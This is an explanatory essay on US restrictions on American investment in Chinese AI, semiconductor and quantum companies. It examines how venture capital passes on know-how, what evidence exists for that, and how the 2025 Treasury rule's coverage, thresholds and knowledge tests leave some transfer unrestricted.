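# Outbound investment restrictions on AI as a barrier to know-how transfer

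## How investment carries know-how and why governments began to restrict it

Outbound investment is investment by a country's own people and firms in companies abroad. The United States long left it almost unrestricted, as part of a policy of open capital markets. Since 2 January 2025, a Treasury Department regulation, the 2025 rule, has banned some American investments in Chinese companies that develop artificial intelligence, advanced semiconductors or quantum technology, and has required investors to report others. The officials behind the rule were less concerned about the money than about the know-how that comes with it, which they wanted to hold back. Know-how is practical knowledge of how to build, run or finance something, much of which people pass on in person and never write down.

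Investment is most clearly linked to the transfer of know-how in venture capital, where investors buy stakes in young private companies and often advise them for years. Buying shares does not in itself teach a company anything, so without this link, a rule restricting investment might do little to limit the transfer of know-how.

### How a venture deal works

A venture capital firm raises money in a fund, usually with a planned life of ten years. The firm acts as the fund's general partner, and its staff choose the companies, negotiate the terms and deal with the founders afterwards. The limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, provide most of the money but do not manage it. The general partner earns mainly from a share of the profits, which it receives only when the fund returns capital to its investors.

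The fund spends the money on equity, or part-ownership. Suppose it pays $10 million for a fifth of a start-up. It profits only if a corporate buyer, or the public on a stock exchange, later pays more for that fifth, and it cannot easily sell in the meantime. The general partner therefore has a strong reason to make the company succeed. The contract usually gives it vetoes over important decisions, and often a seat on the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. A limited partner ordinarily has no such contact, since its money reaches the start-up through the fund, and the founders may never meet any of its staff.

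### What an investor passes on

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms, gives a fair idea of how much contact investors have with the companies they fund. In the 2016 working-paper version, about 60 percent of respondents reported dealing with these companies at least once a week, and more than a quarter did so several times a week. The typical respondent held five board seats and spent 18 hours of a 55-hour week working with the companies.

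Investors spend much of that time giving advice. About 87 percent of respondents said they guided strategy, and 65 percent said they helped with operations. Given the chance to list other activities, some mentioned technical advice and help with expansion abroad. The advice can also be forceful. By an earlier estimate cited in the survey paper, only about a third of venture-backed companies still have a founder as chief executive when they go public.

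Investors also transfer know-how by helping companies hire. In the survey, 58 percent of investors helped to recruit board members and 46 percent helped to recruit employees. For an AI developer, help with hiring may matter more than any advice from the investor, because an engineer who has already trained a large model elsewhere brings the methods to the new company.

Investors also introduced their companies to customers (69 percent) and to other investors for later rounds (72 percent). They put portfolio companies in touch with one another, so that a founder can ask someone who has already solved the same problem. One deal may give a company access to several investors' networks, because the average venture firm makes about 65 percent of its investments jointly with other venture firms, often to bring in expertise it lacks.

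Founders may learn from an investor before they receive any money. In the survey, the average firm spent 118 hours per deal on due diligence, the investigation an investor carries out before buying, and called ten references. In a technical field, the investor may bring in specialists to test the company's plans, and founders can learn a good deal from which parts the specialists criticize. How much they learn is unknown, since the survey did not measure it.

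An investor's reputation helps a company without directly teaching it anything. When a well-known investor backs a company, customers, recruits and other funds take it as a sign that somebody competent has looked at the company and liked it, and further money follows. Founders seem willing to accept worse terms for this. Gompers and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hsu in which high-quality venture firms won deals while offering lower valuations than their rivals, so founders gave up a larger share of their company for the same cash.

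These findings are investors' own reports, and investors have an interest in looking useful. Their other answers make this somewhat less of a concern, since 49 percent ranked choosing the right company first as a source of value, only 27 percent ranked help after the investment first, and very few named their own contribution as the main cause of a success. Sørensen, whom Gompers and colleagues also cite, estimates that roughly 40 percent of the value venture investors add comes from such help and 60 percent from finding and picking good companies. The help therefore looks real, but much of the success of venture-backed companies reflects selection, and a strong start-up remains strong if it loses its American backer. The survey did not cover Chinese AI companies separately, and the evidence on them comes from deal records.

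### Executive Order 14105

On 9 August 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14105* (2023), the legal basis of the 2025 rule. The order uses the term "intangible benefits" for this help, which investors provide besides money. Biden's examples were greater standing and prominence, managerial assistance, networks of investors and of talent, access to markets, and easier access to further financing. The list resembles the survey's description of venture capital. It does not include technical instruction, but Biden left room for other benefits.

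According to the order, "countries of concern" (the annex lists only China, with Hong Kong and Macau) pursue long-term strategies to advance technologies that their armed forces and intelligence services need. They remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, so a commercial advance can become a military one. Progress in chips, quantum technology and AI speeds up computing, which helps with weapons design and code-breaking. The intangible benefits of American investments may make that progress faster and more likely to succeed. On this basis Biden declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate transactions with foreigners in response to an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad.

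The order contains little evidence for the investment step of the argument, which is the step that needs it. Biden found that countries of concern "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" American investments, which could be true even if none had yet done so, and he cited no case of it happening.

In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order* (2023), a reporter asked why it should matter whether a Chinese company's shares trade on an exchange. An official answered that China does not need American money because it exports more capital than it imports: "The thing they don't have is the know-how." Venture and private equity investors introduce companies to experts and to each other, whereas somebody who buys shares on the Chinese stock market usually provides no know-how. So the administration planned to exempt such passive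 investments. The policy therefore cannot be judged by how much money it keeps out of China. If the help continues without the money, or if Chinese companies can get equivalent help elsewhere, the ban fails to achieve its purpose.

### The gap between export controls and inbound screening

The United States already had two large bodies of law to prevent the loss of sensitive technology. Export controls forbid the transfer of listed goods, software and technology to certain destinations and users, or require a licence for it. Under inbound screening, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can restrict them.

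Suppose that, before 2025, a partner at a Californian fund bought a tenth of a Beijing start-up that trains language models, joined its board, found it a head of engineering and introduced it to customers in Singapore. CFIUS could not review the deal because no foreigner had bought an American business. Provided the partner handed over no controlled technical data, no item listed under export controls had left the country. Unless the start-up was on a government blacklist, neither the CFIUS rules nor export controls entitled officials to stop the deal or be told about it.

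Export controls cover some know-how. The National Law Review reported that an early version of the 2018 export control bill used the word in its definition of "technology". But the controls depend on somebody having identified the technology in advance, and no list includes advice on whom to promote or when to raise the next funding round. *A New National Security Instrument* (Benson and Allen, 2023), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the absence of any authority over outbound capital, "both funding and know-how", a conspicuous missing piece.

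*President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023) also records a more practical argument. The United States already banned or restricted exports of many of these technologies to China. China would not need to import them if its own companies could make them, and the Treasury Department argued that American investors who helped those companies do so undermined the export controls.

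How much harm the gap did was less clear. Benson and Allen supported closing it but judged the effect of American investment on Chinese AI development to be minimal. The United States supplied only about five percent of foreign investment in China in 2021 and 2022, according to the *American Journal of International Law*, which concluded that the programme could reach its goals only if other countries joined. These findings give reason to doubt that the gap did much harm, but they do not settle the question. The five percent figure covers the whole economy, and a few well-connected investors could matter more to AI companies than their share of the money suggests, although nobody had measured whether they did.

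Japan, South Korea and Taiwan already had outbound investment screening but seldom used it, according to Benson and Allen. In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, agreed at Hiroshima that measures on outbound investment could be an important complement to export controls and inbound screening. The following month the European Commission announced that it was examining the idea.

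### From the 2018 reform to the final rule

Congress considered reviewing some outbound deals in 2018, when it overhauled inbound screening through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. The bill's first version would have let CFIUS review joint ventures and similar arrangements abroad in which an American critical technology company contributed intellectual property together with "associated support". According to *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, the sponsors wanted the government to be able to alter or block such deals where they could release important technologies that export controls did not yet cover.

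American companies lobbied against the clause, as Mondaq's *New CFIUS Law Moves to Protect Emerging Technologies and Personal Information* recounts. The Senate Banking Committee removed the language on joint ventures, which American Action Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process* counted among the committee's most consequential changes. Congress reformed export controls instead. Hanke (2021), in *David Hanke Testimony*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported the final screening law partly because the export control reform came with it. The clause would in any case have missed most of the conduct that later worried the White House, because it covered technology companies that shared their intellectual property. Venture funds have money and contacts but seldom any patents,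 so the clause probably would not have covered them.

The idea came back in 2021 with the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act. Its 2023 version would have set up a new committee of agencies, which some called a "reverse CFIUS", to review, block or modify American investments in countries of concern (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Neither version passed, and a 2022 attempt to put outbound review into the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American chip factories, also failed. That December, Congress instead asked the Treasury and Commerce departments to report on a possible programme. The departments reported in March 2023. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Treasury, Commerce Issue Reports to Congress Outlining Proposed Outbound Investment Initiative*, they had in mind investments that could advance military and dual-use technology and that export controls and sanctions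 did not cover.

On 25 July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to attach the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, by Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn, to the annual defence bill. The measure covered more technologies than Biden's order would, but it only required investors to notify the government and did not ban any investments. The House bill had no equivalent, and the measure did not become law. Congress first put an outbound investment programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) of December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

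Biden's order therefore came first, two weeks after the Senate vote, and left the details to the Treasury Department. The department rejected the CFIUS model of judging each deal and decided that investors would have to determine for themselves whether a transaction was prohibited, notifiable (allowed, but must be reported to the Treasury) or outside the programme.

For AI, the hard part was deciding which developers to cover. In August 2023 the department was considering a ban on investment in developers of systems with exclusively military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses, and a notification requirement for certain others, such as cybersecurity tools. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because the same model can write advertisements or sort intercepted messages. The draft regulations of June 2024 added a test based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations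 used to train a model. This number is written as a power of ten, so 10^25 operations is ten times as many as 10^24.

The Treasury Department received more than 40 comment letters on the draft rule. One commenter objected that the restrictions rested on misconceptions about China's government and businesses that no evidence supported. In the final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the department replied by citing the president's finding in the order, without offering cases of its own. According to the department's chronology, it issued the rule on 28 October 2024, to take effect on 2 January 2025.

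## American venture investment in Chinese AI before the rule

Before the Treasury Department issued its final rule, two inquiries gathered evidence on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Researchers at Georgetown University counted deals in a commercial database, and a committee of the House of Representatives obtained internal documents from five American venture firms. Their work gives a fairly good picture of the money invested, but there is much less evidence on know-how transfer, and the best of it concerns chip companies.

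### How much money Americans invested

In February 2023 Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*. They searched Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding, for investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. They found that 167 American investors took part in 401 of the 2,299 transactions, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals brought in $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

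The $40.2 billion includes money from non-American investors who joined the same rounds as Americans. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round and Chinese funds supplied the rest, the total included all $100 million. CSET said it did not know how much of the money was American. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, a republished Nikkei Asia article, nevertheless reported that Americans had put more than $40 billion into the companies. *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise described $40.29 billion as funding from 243 American investors, in 760 deals between 2015 and 2023.

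American investors tended to join large rounds. Dividing CSET's totals by the number of deals gives an average of about $100 million for deals with an American investor and about $37 million for the rest. The totals are consistent with Americans drawing in other investors, but also with Americans picking companies that others already wanted to fund.

Most Chinese AI companies raised money without American investors. CSET found that 92 percent of the deals with no American participant involved only Chinese investors. These roughly 1,750 deals made up about three-quarters of all deals in the study.

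American venture investment in China was falling well before any ban. *Chinese tech will lose more than money*, an August 2023 article in The China Project, cites figures from the research firm Rhodium Group showing that this investment, across all sectors, fell from a peak of $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, the lowest in ten years. AI had been the American funds' most frequent target in China from 2014 to 2019. The 2025 rule could therefore stop only what remained of this investment, or keep it from recovering.

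The House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP's Investors* (2024) is narrower and more detailed. The committee, which studies American competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), examined GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Walden International and Sequoia Capital China. According to its press release, it began with the first four in July 2023 because public data placed them among the leading American venture investors in Chinese AI, and added Sequoia that October (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024).

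The firms listed their AI and chip investments and gave details of some. The committee's staff interviewed executives and searched Chinese-language sources for the companies' ties to the armed forces, the police and the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Some answers were incomplete. GSR, for example, refused to give exact amounts for several companies, citing Chinese data rules.

The committee found that the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies it considered harmful to human rights or American security, including more than $1.9 billion in AI companies. It called its results a significant understatement because it had looked at only five firms and mainly at companies with public links to the military or to abuses. That is a fair point about the total, but the $1.9 billion needs two corrections as a measure of American help for Chinese AI development.

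ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, received about $1.4 billion, nearly three-quarters of the investment the committee found. Sequoia first backed the company in 2014, years before anyone was training large language models. The committee found only $32 million in companies that develop generative AI, of which $30 million went to Moonshot AI, a language-model developer founded in 2023.

The committee also counted investments in renminbi, China's currency. American venture firms ran renminbi funds alongside their dollar funds, in some cases to invest in industries where China restricts foreign capital. Sequoia told the committee that its Chinese arm's renminbi funds had no American limited partners. Sequoia China invested the equivalent of about $76 million in renminbi in 4Paradigm, an AI developer that supplies the Chinese military, but only about $5 million from a dollar fund with American limited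 partners. The committee counted both because the two kinds of fund often shared general partners, contacts and a name, so a founder could get much the same help from either. This is arguably the better way to count for a policy aimed at know-how, but the total includes capital that isn't American.

### What the inquiries found about know-how

Weinstein and Luong found that 91 percent of the American deals came at venture stages, when a company has most to learn. They described the mentorship, name recognition and networks that early investors can provide. They did not try to measure what investors tell founders, and a database of funding rounds contains little about it. Weinstein gave most weight to name recognition, which does not transfer know-how. She told Nikkei Asia, in the article that KrASIA republished, that Chinese AI companies would find the money anyway but gained from being able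 to say that Intel had backed them.

CSET therefore recommended caution. The government could not yet monitor these investments effectively, so Weinstein and Luong proposed a pilot programme to collect data. They also asked officials to define the purpose of a screening regime before creating one.

The House committee had better access, and a section of its report on expertise described help with expanding abroad, managing a company, hiring, and gaining credibility with other investors. Much of the evidence is the firms' own general statements. Walden wrote that it often helped its companies identify talent. A GGV partner described working as "a part time therapist" to founders facing decisions such as lay-offs, and GGV ran a finance course with Tsinghua University for its companies. Venture firms ordinarily provide such services and have an incentive to advertise them.

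The evidence is more specific for some companies than for others, as a selection from the committee's report shows.

| Company | Money | Help the committee described |
|---|---|---|
| AMEC (chip-making equipment) | About $38 million from Walden, $7 million from Qualcomm Ventures | Two Walden executives on the board at different times; advice on strategy and team building; introductions to shareholders and customers |
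| ByteDance (TikTok's owner) | About $1.4 billion from Sequoia and Sequoia China | Board seat for the head of Sequoia China; reported lobbying of American officials on TikTok's behalf |
| Moqi (fingerprint recognition) | $10–20 million from GSR | Board seat |
| Megvii (facial recognition) | $15–20 million from GGV | None specific to the company |
| Moonshot AI (language models) | $30 million from Sequoia China | None specific to the company |

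The AMEC case comes closest to the transfer that worried the White House. Lip-Bu Tan, Walden's founder, had been chief executive of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software. He sat on the boards of both AMEC and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and said publicly that he had advised AMEC on its planning and staff. He spent years using his rare technical and commercial experience to help Chinese companies in an industry that American export controls were later meant to hold back. Chinese-language descriptions of Walden also include the phrase "assists in technology transfer", although the committee did not identify any technology that Walden had transferred.

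The committee found nothing comparable for AI developers. Its entry on Moonshot points to a different source of know-how, the founders' earlier work, which a ban on investment does not take away. The entry quotes a news report that the core founding team had worked on Google's Gemini and Bard models and on the Chinese models Pangu and Wudao.

The most concrete account of technical teaching in AI comes from Tim Fist, then a fellow at CNAS, who told The China Project in an interview that American venture firms paid experienced people from places such as OpenAI and DeepMind to advise the companies they backed. He called the transfer "fairly fuzzy" and described it as a series of conversations, with some notes and documents, that led a company to approach a technical problem in a particular way, without anyone having to hand over secret files. His account is plausible, but he gave no example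 of a Chinese company that had received such advice, so how often this happened is unknown.

### Whether an investor's help changes a company

Even a full record of meetings would not show that they made a difference, because investors may have picked companies that would have done well anyway. Sørensen's estimate of how much investors' help matters depends on a mathematical model of how investors and founders find each other. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend used airline timetables to observe the effect of contact more directly.

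Their idea was to look at companies that an investor had already chosen, and to find something that changed how often the investor visited without otherwise affecting the company, such as a new flight route. Suppose a fund in Boston owns part of a company in a city that its partners can reach only by changing planes. If an airline opens a direct route, the partners can go there and back in a day, so they visit more often, but the company is still the one they picked years before. If investors added value only by choosing well, the new route should make no difference to how well the company does.

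The sample covered 22,986 American venture-backed companies from 1977 to 2006. In 1,131 cases, a new route shortened the round trip between a company and its lead investor, by an average of 126 minutes. Bernstein and his co-authors used difference-in-differences, comparing how these companies changed afterwards with how others changed over the same period. The companies with shorter trips produced 3.1 percent more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8 percent more often. Their probability of going public rose by 1.0 percent, and their probability of either going public or being sold at a good price rose by 1.4 percent.

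Airlines may open routes to booming cities, where companies would prosper anyway, so the study controlled for local conditions at both ends of each route in every year. The results also held for routes that airlines opened because of a merger or a new hub, reasons that have little to do with any one start-up. In a separate survey of 306 venture capitalists, almost 90 percent agreed that they would visit a company more often if they could fly there direct.

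This is good evidence that contact with an investor makes companies more inventive, and it supports the general premise of the 2025 rule. The effects look small, but they come from saving just two hours on a journey. Scaling them up to estimate what would happen if a company lost its investor entirely would be guesswork.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that the benefit came mainly from lead investors, who usually organise the deal and stay closest to the company. The other investors mostly supply capital. CSET's 401 transactions include every deal in which any American took part, even as a minor participant. If the American pattern holds in China, probably far fewer than 401 deals transferred much know-how.

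The result is hard to apply to Chinese AI. The study measured the value of an investor's attention, and nothing in it suggests that the investor has to be American. If the rule forces a Californian fund out of a Shanghai start-up and a Shanghai fund takes its place, the new investor can visit every week without flying. On the airline evidence alone, the company might even gain. Because the study covered only American companies, it could not test whether an American investor knows something useful that a Chinese one does not.

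A smaller problem is that the data end in 2006, before modern machine learning. Another is that the study counted patents, which capture little of what an AI developer learns about preparing data or keeping a long training run stable. Developers often keep such methods secret or publish them without a patent.

### What flows back to the investor

Knowledge can also travel from the company to its investor. Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows*, studied 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. Whenever a country's companies first invested in an American start-up in a field of technology, the economists tracked that country's American patents in the field. They compared these with the country's American patents in a similar field where its companies had never made such an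 investment.

After the investment, the country's patenting in the field rose by 17 percent relative to the comparison field, and its citations of patents in the field rose by 31 percent. The two fields had followed similar trends for the five years before the investment. After backing a start-up, the investing corporations also cited its patents more often, which is more direct evidence that they were learning from it. The effects were larger in fields that draw heavily on academic research and particularly large for Chinese investors, although the sample contained few Chinese investments and most were recent.

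Akcigit and colleagues call these results correlations. A country that decides to catch up in robotics, for example, may invest in American robotics companies while also spending more on its own laboratories. Its patents would then increase even if the investors learned nothing.

The study strengthens the case that venture deals carry technical knowledge across borders, especially in a research-heavy field such as AI. But the knowledge it traced went to the investor's country. If American investors in China learned the same way, a ban on their investments also cuts off a source of information about Chinese technology.

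It is uncertain how much American investors learned, and the 17 percent figure should not be applied to them. Foreign corporations tended to invest in fields where their own country was behind the United States, so they had more to learn than an American investor in China usually would. They also had laboratories where they could use what they learned. The investment arms of Intel and Qualcomm both took part in Chinese AI deals, according to *U.S. investors have plowed billions into China's AI sector, report shows* (Alper, 2023), and their parent companies have such laboratories too. Sequoia has none and could at most pass an idea on to another company in its portfolio.

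There is little direct evidence that Americans learned from these investments. *Examining US Investments in China* (Gao, 2023), an analyst note from the data company PitchBook, describes two decades of American venture investment in China as good for both sides, but the only American benefit it names is the financial one of access to a huge and fast-growing market. The House committee collected examples of American help to China and did not look for what Americans learned in return. It did record that GGV called itself "one fund" across the two countries in 2018. Partners who worked that closely could have taken ideas about products and business models in either direction.

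As evidence of what the receiving company learns, Akcigit and colleagues cite earlier research that established a causal link between foreign direct investment and the productivity of the companies that received it. This finding is consistent with the White House's argument. However, foreign direct investment usually gives the foreign owner lasting influence over a business, and the owner often brings in its own managers and processes, whereas a venture fund typically holds a minority stake.

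### Chinese founders and funds already had many of the skills

Critics of the policy argued that it came too late because Chinese companies no longer needed American investors' help. Gary Rieschel, founding managing partner of the Shanghai venture firm Qiming, told The China Project that when the firm began investing in 2006, experienced chief executives were hard to find and many companies needed advice on the basics of organising a business. Later there were plenty of chief executives but few complete management teams. By 2023, he said, an investor could usually find both. Another investor, who had long worked in China and spoke anonymously, called the unique value of Silicon Valley investors a "myth" and saw little difference between capable investors there and those in China, Singapore, Germany or Israel.

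Both had a commercial interest in saying so, but their account agrees with a 2021 paper by Anton Malkin that the House Select Committee on the CCP quotes. Malkin wrote that renminbi funds by then made up the vast majority of Chinese venture funds, but that foreign firms had originally provided both the capital and the expertise. If this is right, Americans did teach an important skill, how to run a venture capital industry, and had largely finished before Washington considered restricting it. The committee conceded as much when it wrote of decades of investment that "this bell cannot be unrung", but concluded that restrictions were therefore urgent.

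Rieschel's argument is strongest for general management, because by 2023 a Chinese investor could teach a Beijing founder how to hire a finance director or prepare for a stock-market listing. It is weaker for the scarcer things an American firm could offer, such as introductions to US customers or conversations with someone who had recently worked at OpenAI, which few Chinese funds could easily have matched. Rieschel also pointed out that Chinese companies in Qiming's portfolio passed advice to each other, as evidence that the order's concerns scarcely applied to his firm. But this means something one company learned from an American could reach many others without further American involvement.

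### The Sequoia and GGV separations

The two best-known American venture firms in China broke up their businesses before any rule required it. Sequoia announced in the summer of 2023 that its Chinese arm would become a separate firm, now called HongShan. GGV followed in September, shortly after the House committee began investigating it. The Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group that favours restrictions, says in *CCP Committee Questions Reasons Behind Some China Investment in U.S* that Sequoia's actual separation took place in 2024.

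The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that Sequoia's American and Chinese businesses had shared profits, contacts and some administrative functions. American limited partners and members of Sequoia's American staff invested in the Chinese funds. Neil Shen, who ran the Chinese business, also held the title of steward of Sequoia Capital as a whole. GGV was even more closely integrated. By 2014 about half of its partners reportedly worked in China, and at least two later worked for both its dollar funds and its renminbi funds. A GGV partner told an interviewer in 2021 that the firm's advantage over most Chinese investors was that it could call colleagues in other regions at any time to help a Chinese company.

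The separations removed at least the financial reason for that advantage, because American partners who no longer share in HongShan's profits gain nothing financially from finding its companies engineers or customers. HongShan also lost the Sequoia name and some of the endorsement that Weinstein thought mattered most. The committee judged that less American technical and managerial expertise would likely reach Chinese companies as a result, and called this a step in the right direction.

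The Chinese partners took what they had already learned with them. Sequoia had set up its Chinese business in 2005, so its senior staff had spent up to 18 years working with one of the most successful venture firms in the world. They knew how it judged founders, structured deals and built companies. They also kept their own contacts, including any Americans still willing to talk to them. Chinese founders often dealt with the same investors as before. Shen went on to lead HongShan and remained on ByteDance's board, and GGV's renminbi business continued under the name Jiyuan Capital.

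The new firms could also learn from American companies by investing in them. The Information reported in November 2023 that HongShan, Sequoia's Chinese arm, had recently invested in two Californian AI start-ups, one building a travel-planning chatbot and the other a tool for cutting long videos into clips, and that several other Chinese funds were making similar investments. CSET had separately found that China was the most common home of foreign investors in leading American AI start-ups, and that Chinese investors made up 5 percent of all investors in those start-ups. Akcigit and colleagues found their strongest signs of learning in this kind of investment, although they studied corporations and HongShan is a venture fund. Outbound rules do not apply to such investments, and where the government can intervene, it does so through CFIUS.

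As of 2023, American investors were still the largest single source of money for Sequoia's Chinese arm, and the House Select Committee on the CCP noted that nothing in the separation prevented them from investing in HongShan. The committee also suspected that the new structure might shield some of this money from scrutiny under Biden's order. An American university endowment could therefore keep financing Chinese AI companies through partners who had learned their trade at an American firm.

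## The 2025 Treasury rule and the know-how it leaves free

The 2025 rule now covers an endowment in that position, but it allows some of the endowment's investments. The endowment's lawyer has to check each deal against the text of the rule, the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024). Whether the rule covers a deal depends on who is investing, what form the deal takes, who receives the money, what that company does, and what the investor knows about it. If a deal falls outside the rule on any of these points, the investor may go ahead without reporting it.

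### The investor and the form of the deal

A US person is any American citizen or permanent resident, any company organised under American law (including its foreign branches), or anybody physically in the United States. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a foreign company's employee becomes a US person while visiting the country, but the employer does not. A partner in a Beijing venture firm is therefore a US person during a week of meetings in San Francisco and may not approve a prohibited deal while there.

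The deal must also be one of six types of covered transaction. Buying shares counts, as does buying a right to shares, such as a convertible loan. Converting that right into shares later counts separately. An ordinary loan does not count, but a loan that gives the lender a share of the profits or a right to appoint directors does. The remaining types are joint ventures with a Chinese partner to work in a listed technology, buying or building operations in China that will lead to such work, and investing as a limited partner in a foreign fund. A fund investment counts if the investor knows that the fund is likely to back Chinese companies in AI, chips or quantum technology, and the fund then makes a deal that the rule would cover if an American made it.

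Some of these transaction types concern know-how more than finance. The U.S. Treasury included joint ventures because they give an American partner the opportunity and incentive to pass on intangible benefits. The rule also covers new operations in China that are planned to do listed work, even if the work never begins, because the department thought intangible benefits were likely to reach the Chinese side anyway.

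The endowment's position under the rule depends largely on where the fund is organised. If it invests in a Californian fund, it makes no covered transaction itself, because the fund is a US person and must follow the rule when it invests the endowment's money. If it invests in a foreign fund, such as one of HongShan's, the endowment itself may be making a covered transaction. Investing through a shell company does not avoid the rule, which also covers indirect transactions.

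### The company and what it does

The rule applies only if the money goes to a covered foreign person, usually a Chinese individual or company that itself carries on a listed activity. A company counts as Chinese if it has its registration, headquarters or principal place of business in China, if the Chinese government controls it, or if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power, wherever it is registered. A start-up that moves abroad therefore still counts as Chinese if, for example, six of its ten directors are Chinese citizens without American citizenship or residence.

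The company's activity determines whether a deal is prohibited or only notifiable. For AI, the rule bans investment in companies that develop systems for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Investors must notify the Treasury of deals with companies that develop models above a lower compute threshold, or systems for uses such as cybersecurity and the control of robots. A notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the company is on one of several government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. A company that only uses somebody else's model doesn't count as a developer unless it strips out the model's safeguards.

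Several commenters asked the Treasury to exempt companies that did only a little listed work. It refused, partly because it saw no way to confine an investor's help to the harmless parts of a business. For example, a director who improves a company's hiring improves it for every team. The department added that young companies could grow much faster with an American investor's intangible benefits, so even a small amount of listed work was a concern.

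A separate test applies to parent companies, which may do no listed work themselves. A parent is a covered foreign person if it has a stake, a board seat or contractual control in a Chinese company that does listed work, and that company accounts for more than 50 percent of the parent's revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. Suppose a Singapore group earns most of its revenue from logistics software but puts 60 percent of its capital expenditure into a Shanghai subsidiary that trains large models. The group is covered even if the subsidiary earns nothing. The Treasury included spending in the test because young companies in expensive fields may have little or no revenue.

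The lawyer applies each of the four measures separately, so 30 percent of revenue and 30 percent of capital expenditure do not add up to 60. But if the group has stakes in several covered companies, the lawyer adds together their shares of each measure, leaving out any company that contributes less than $50,000 to that measure.

The parent test does not fit well with the Treasury's reason for refusing a minimum level of activity. If the Shanghai subsidiary accounted for 40 percent of each measure, an American fund could buy into the Singapore group and put a partner on its board, provided the fund had no reason to know that its money was meant for Shanghai. The partner could then advise the people who run the subsidiary. The Treasury argued that above 50 percent an investor's intangible benefits are likely to reach the Chinese company, but they could easily reach it at 40 percent. Some cut-off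 was probably unavoidable, because without one a multinational with one small Chinese laboratory would be closed to American investors.

### What the investor has to find out

The rule applies only if the investor knew the relevant facts at the time of the deal. Knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable and "reason to know" it. Treasury treats investors as knowing whatever a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed, so they cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. Treasury considers what they asked the company, which contractual assurances they sought, which databases they searched, and whether they ignored warning signs such as evasive answers.

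Investors told the Treasury Department that this would be hard in China, where the company itself often holds the only reliable information. Some asked for a safe harbour, which would protect anyone who took certain steps from penalties, and others asked for a published list of covered companies. The department refused both. It thought a list would quickly go out of date and miss young companies that officials had not heard of, and that companies might restructure to stay off it. It also thought that investors usually knew more about early-stage companies than the government did.

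If an American fund finds during due diligence that a deal would be prohibited, it has to drop the deal, but the founders keep whatever they learned from the fund's questions. They probably learn little from the extra questions the rule calls for, about ownership and end uses. They might learn more from technical questions, which the rule does not restrict.

The timing of the knowledge test leaves a larger gap. If a company moves into a listed activity after an American has invested, and the investor had no reason to expect it, the investor may keep the stake and has no duty to monitor the company. An investor who later learns that the company was already doing listed work at the time of the deal must notify the Treasury within 30 days.

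The rule also does not cover stakes acquired before 2 January 2025. An American investor who joined the board of a Chinese AI developer in 2023 can therefore stay on it, advising the founders and helping them hire. Buying more shares in a later funding round is a new transaction, and the Treasury declined to exempt such rounds, so the rule can stop investors from putting in more money even as they continue to advise the company.

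### Duties beyond the investor's own deals

An American firm cannot avoid the rule by registering its fund in the Cayman Islands. The rule treats a foreign entity as controlled if an American person or firm holds more than half of its votes or its board's votes, or is its general partner or investment adviser. The American party must notify the Treasury of the entity's notifiable deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. The department considers whether that party used its shareholder rights, trained staff, and set up and audited internal controls when judging those steps.

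The rule allows a foreign fund that no American controls to make purchases that are prohibited for American funds. To keep Americans from arranging such purchases, it bans a US person from "knowingly directing" a foreign company's transaction that would be prohibited for an American. The ban applies to officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities who use their authority to order or approve the deal. In the U.S. Treasury's examples, an American who votes for the purchase on an investment committee breaks the rule, but an American accountant who examines the target's finances on the managers' instructions does not, because the accountant has no power to decide on the purchase.

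Americans at foreign funds may still direct notifiable deals without reporting them. The COINS Act will close this gap only once the Treasury issues regulations under it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026).

An American with authority at a foreign fund can avoid liability by recusing themselves from the deal. They must not recommend or approve it, work on its documents or negotiate with the company. Someone who has already begun negotiating can still avoid liability by withdrawing as soon as they learn that the deal would be prohibited for an American, as long as the fund has not yet approved it.

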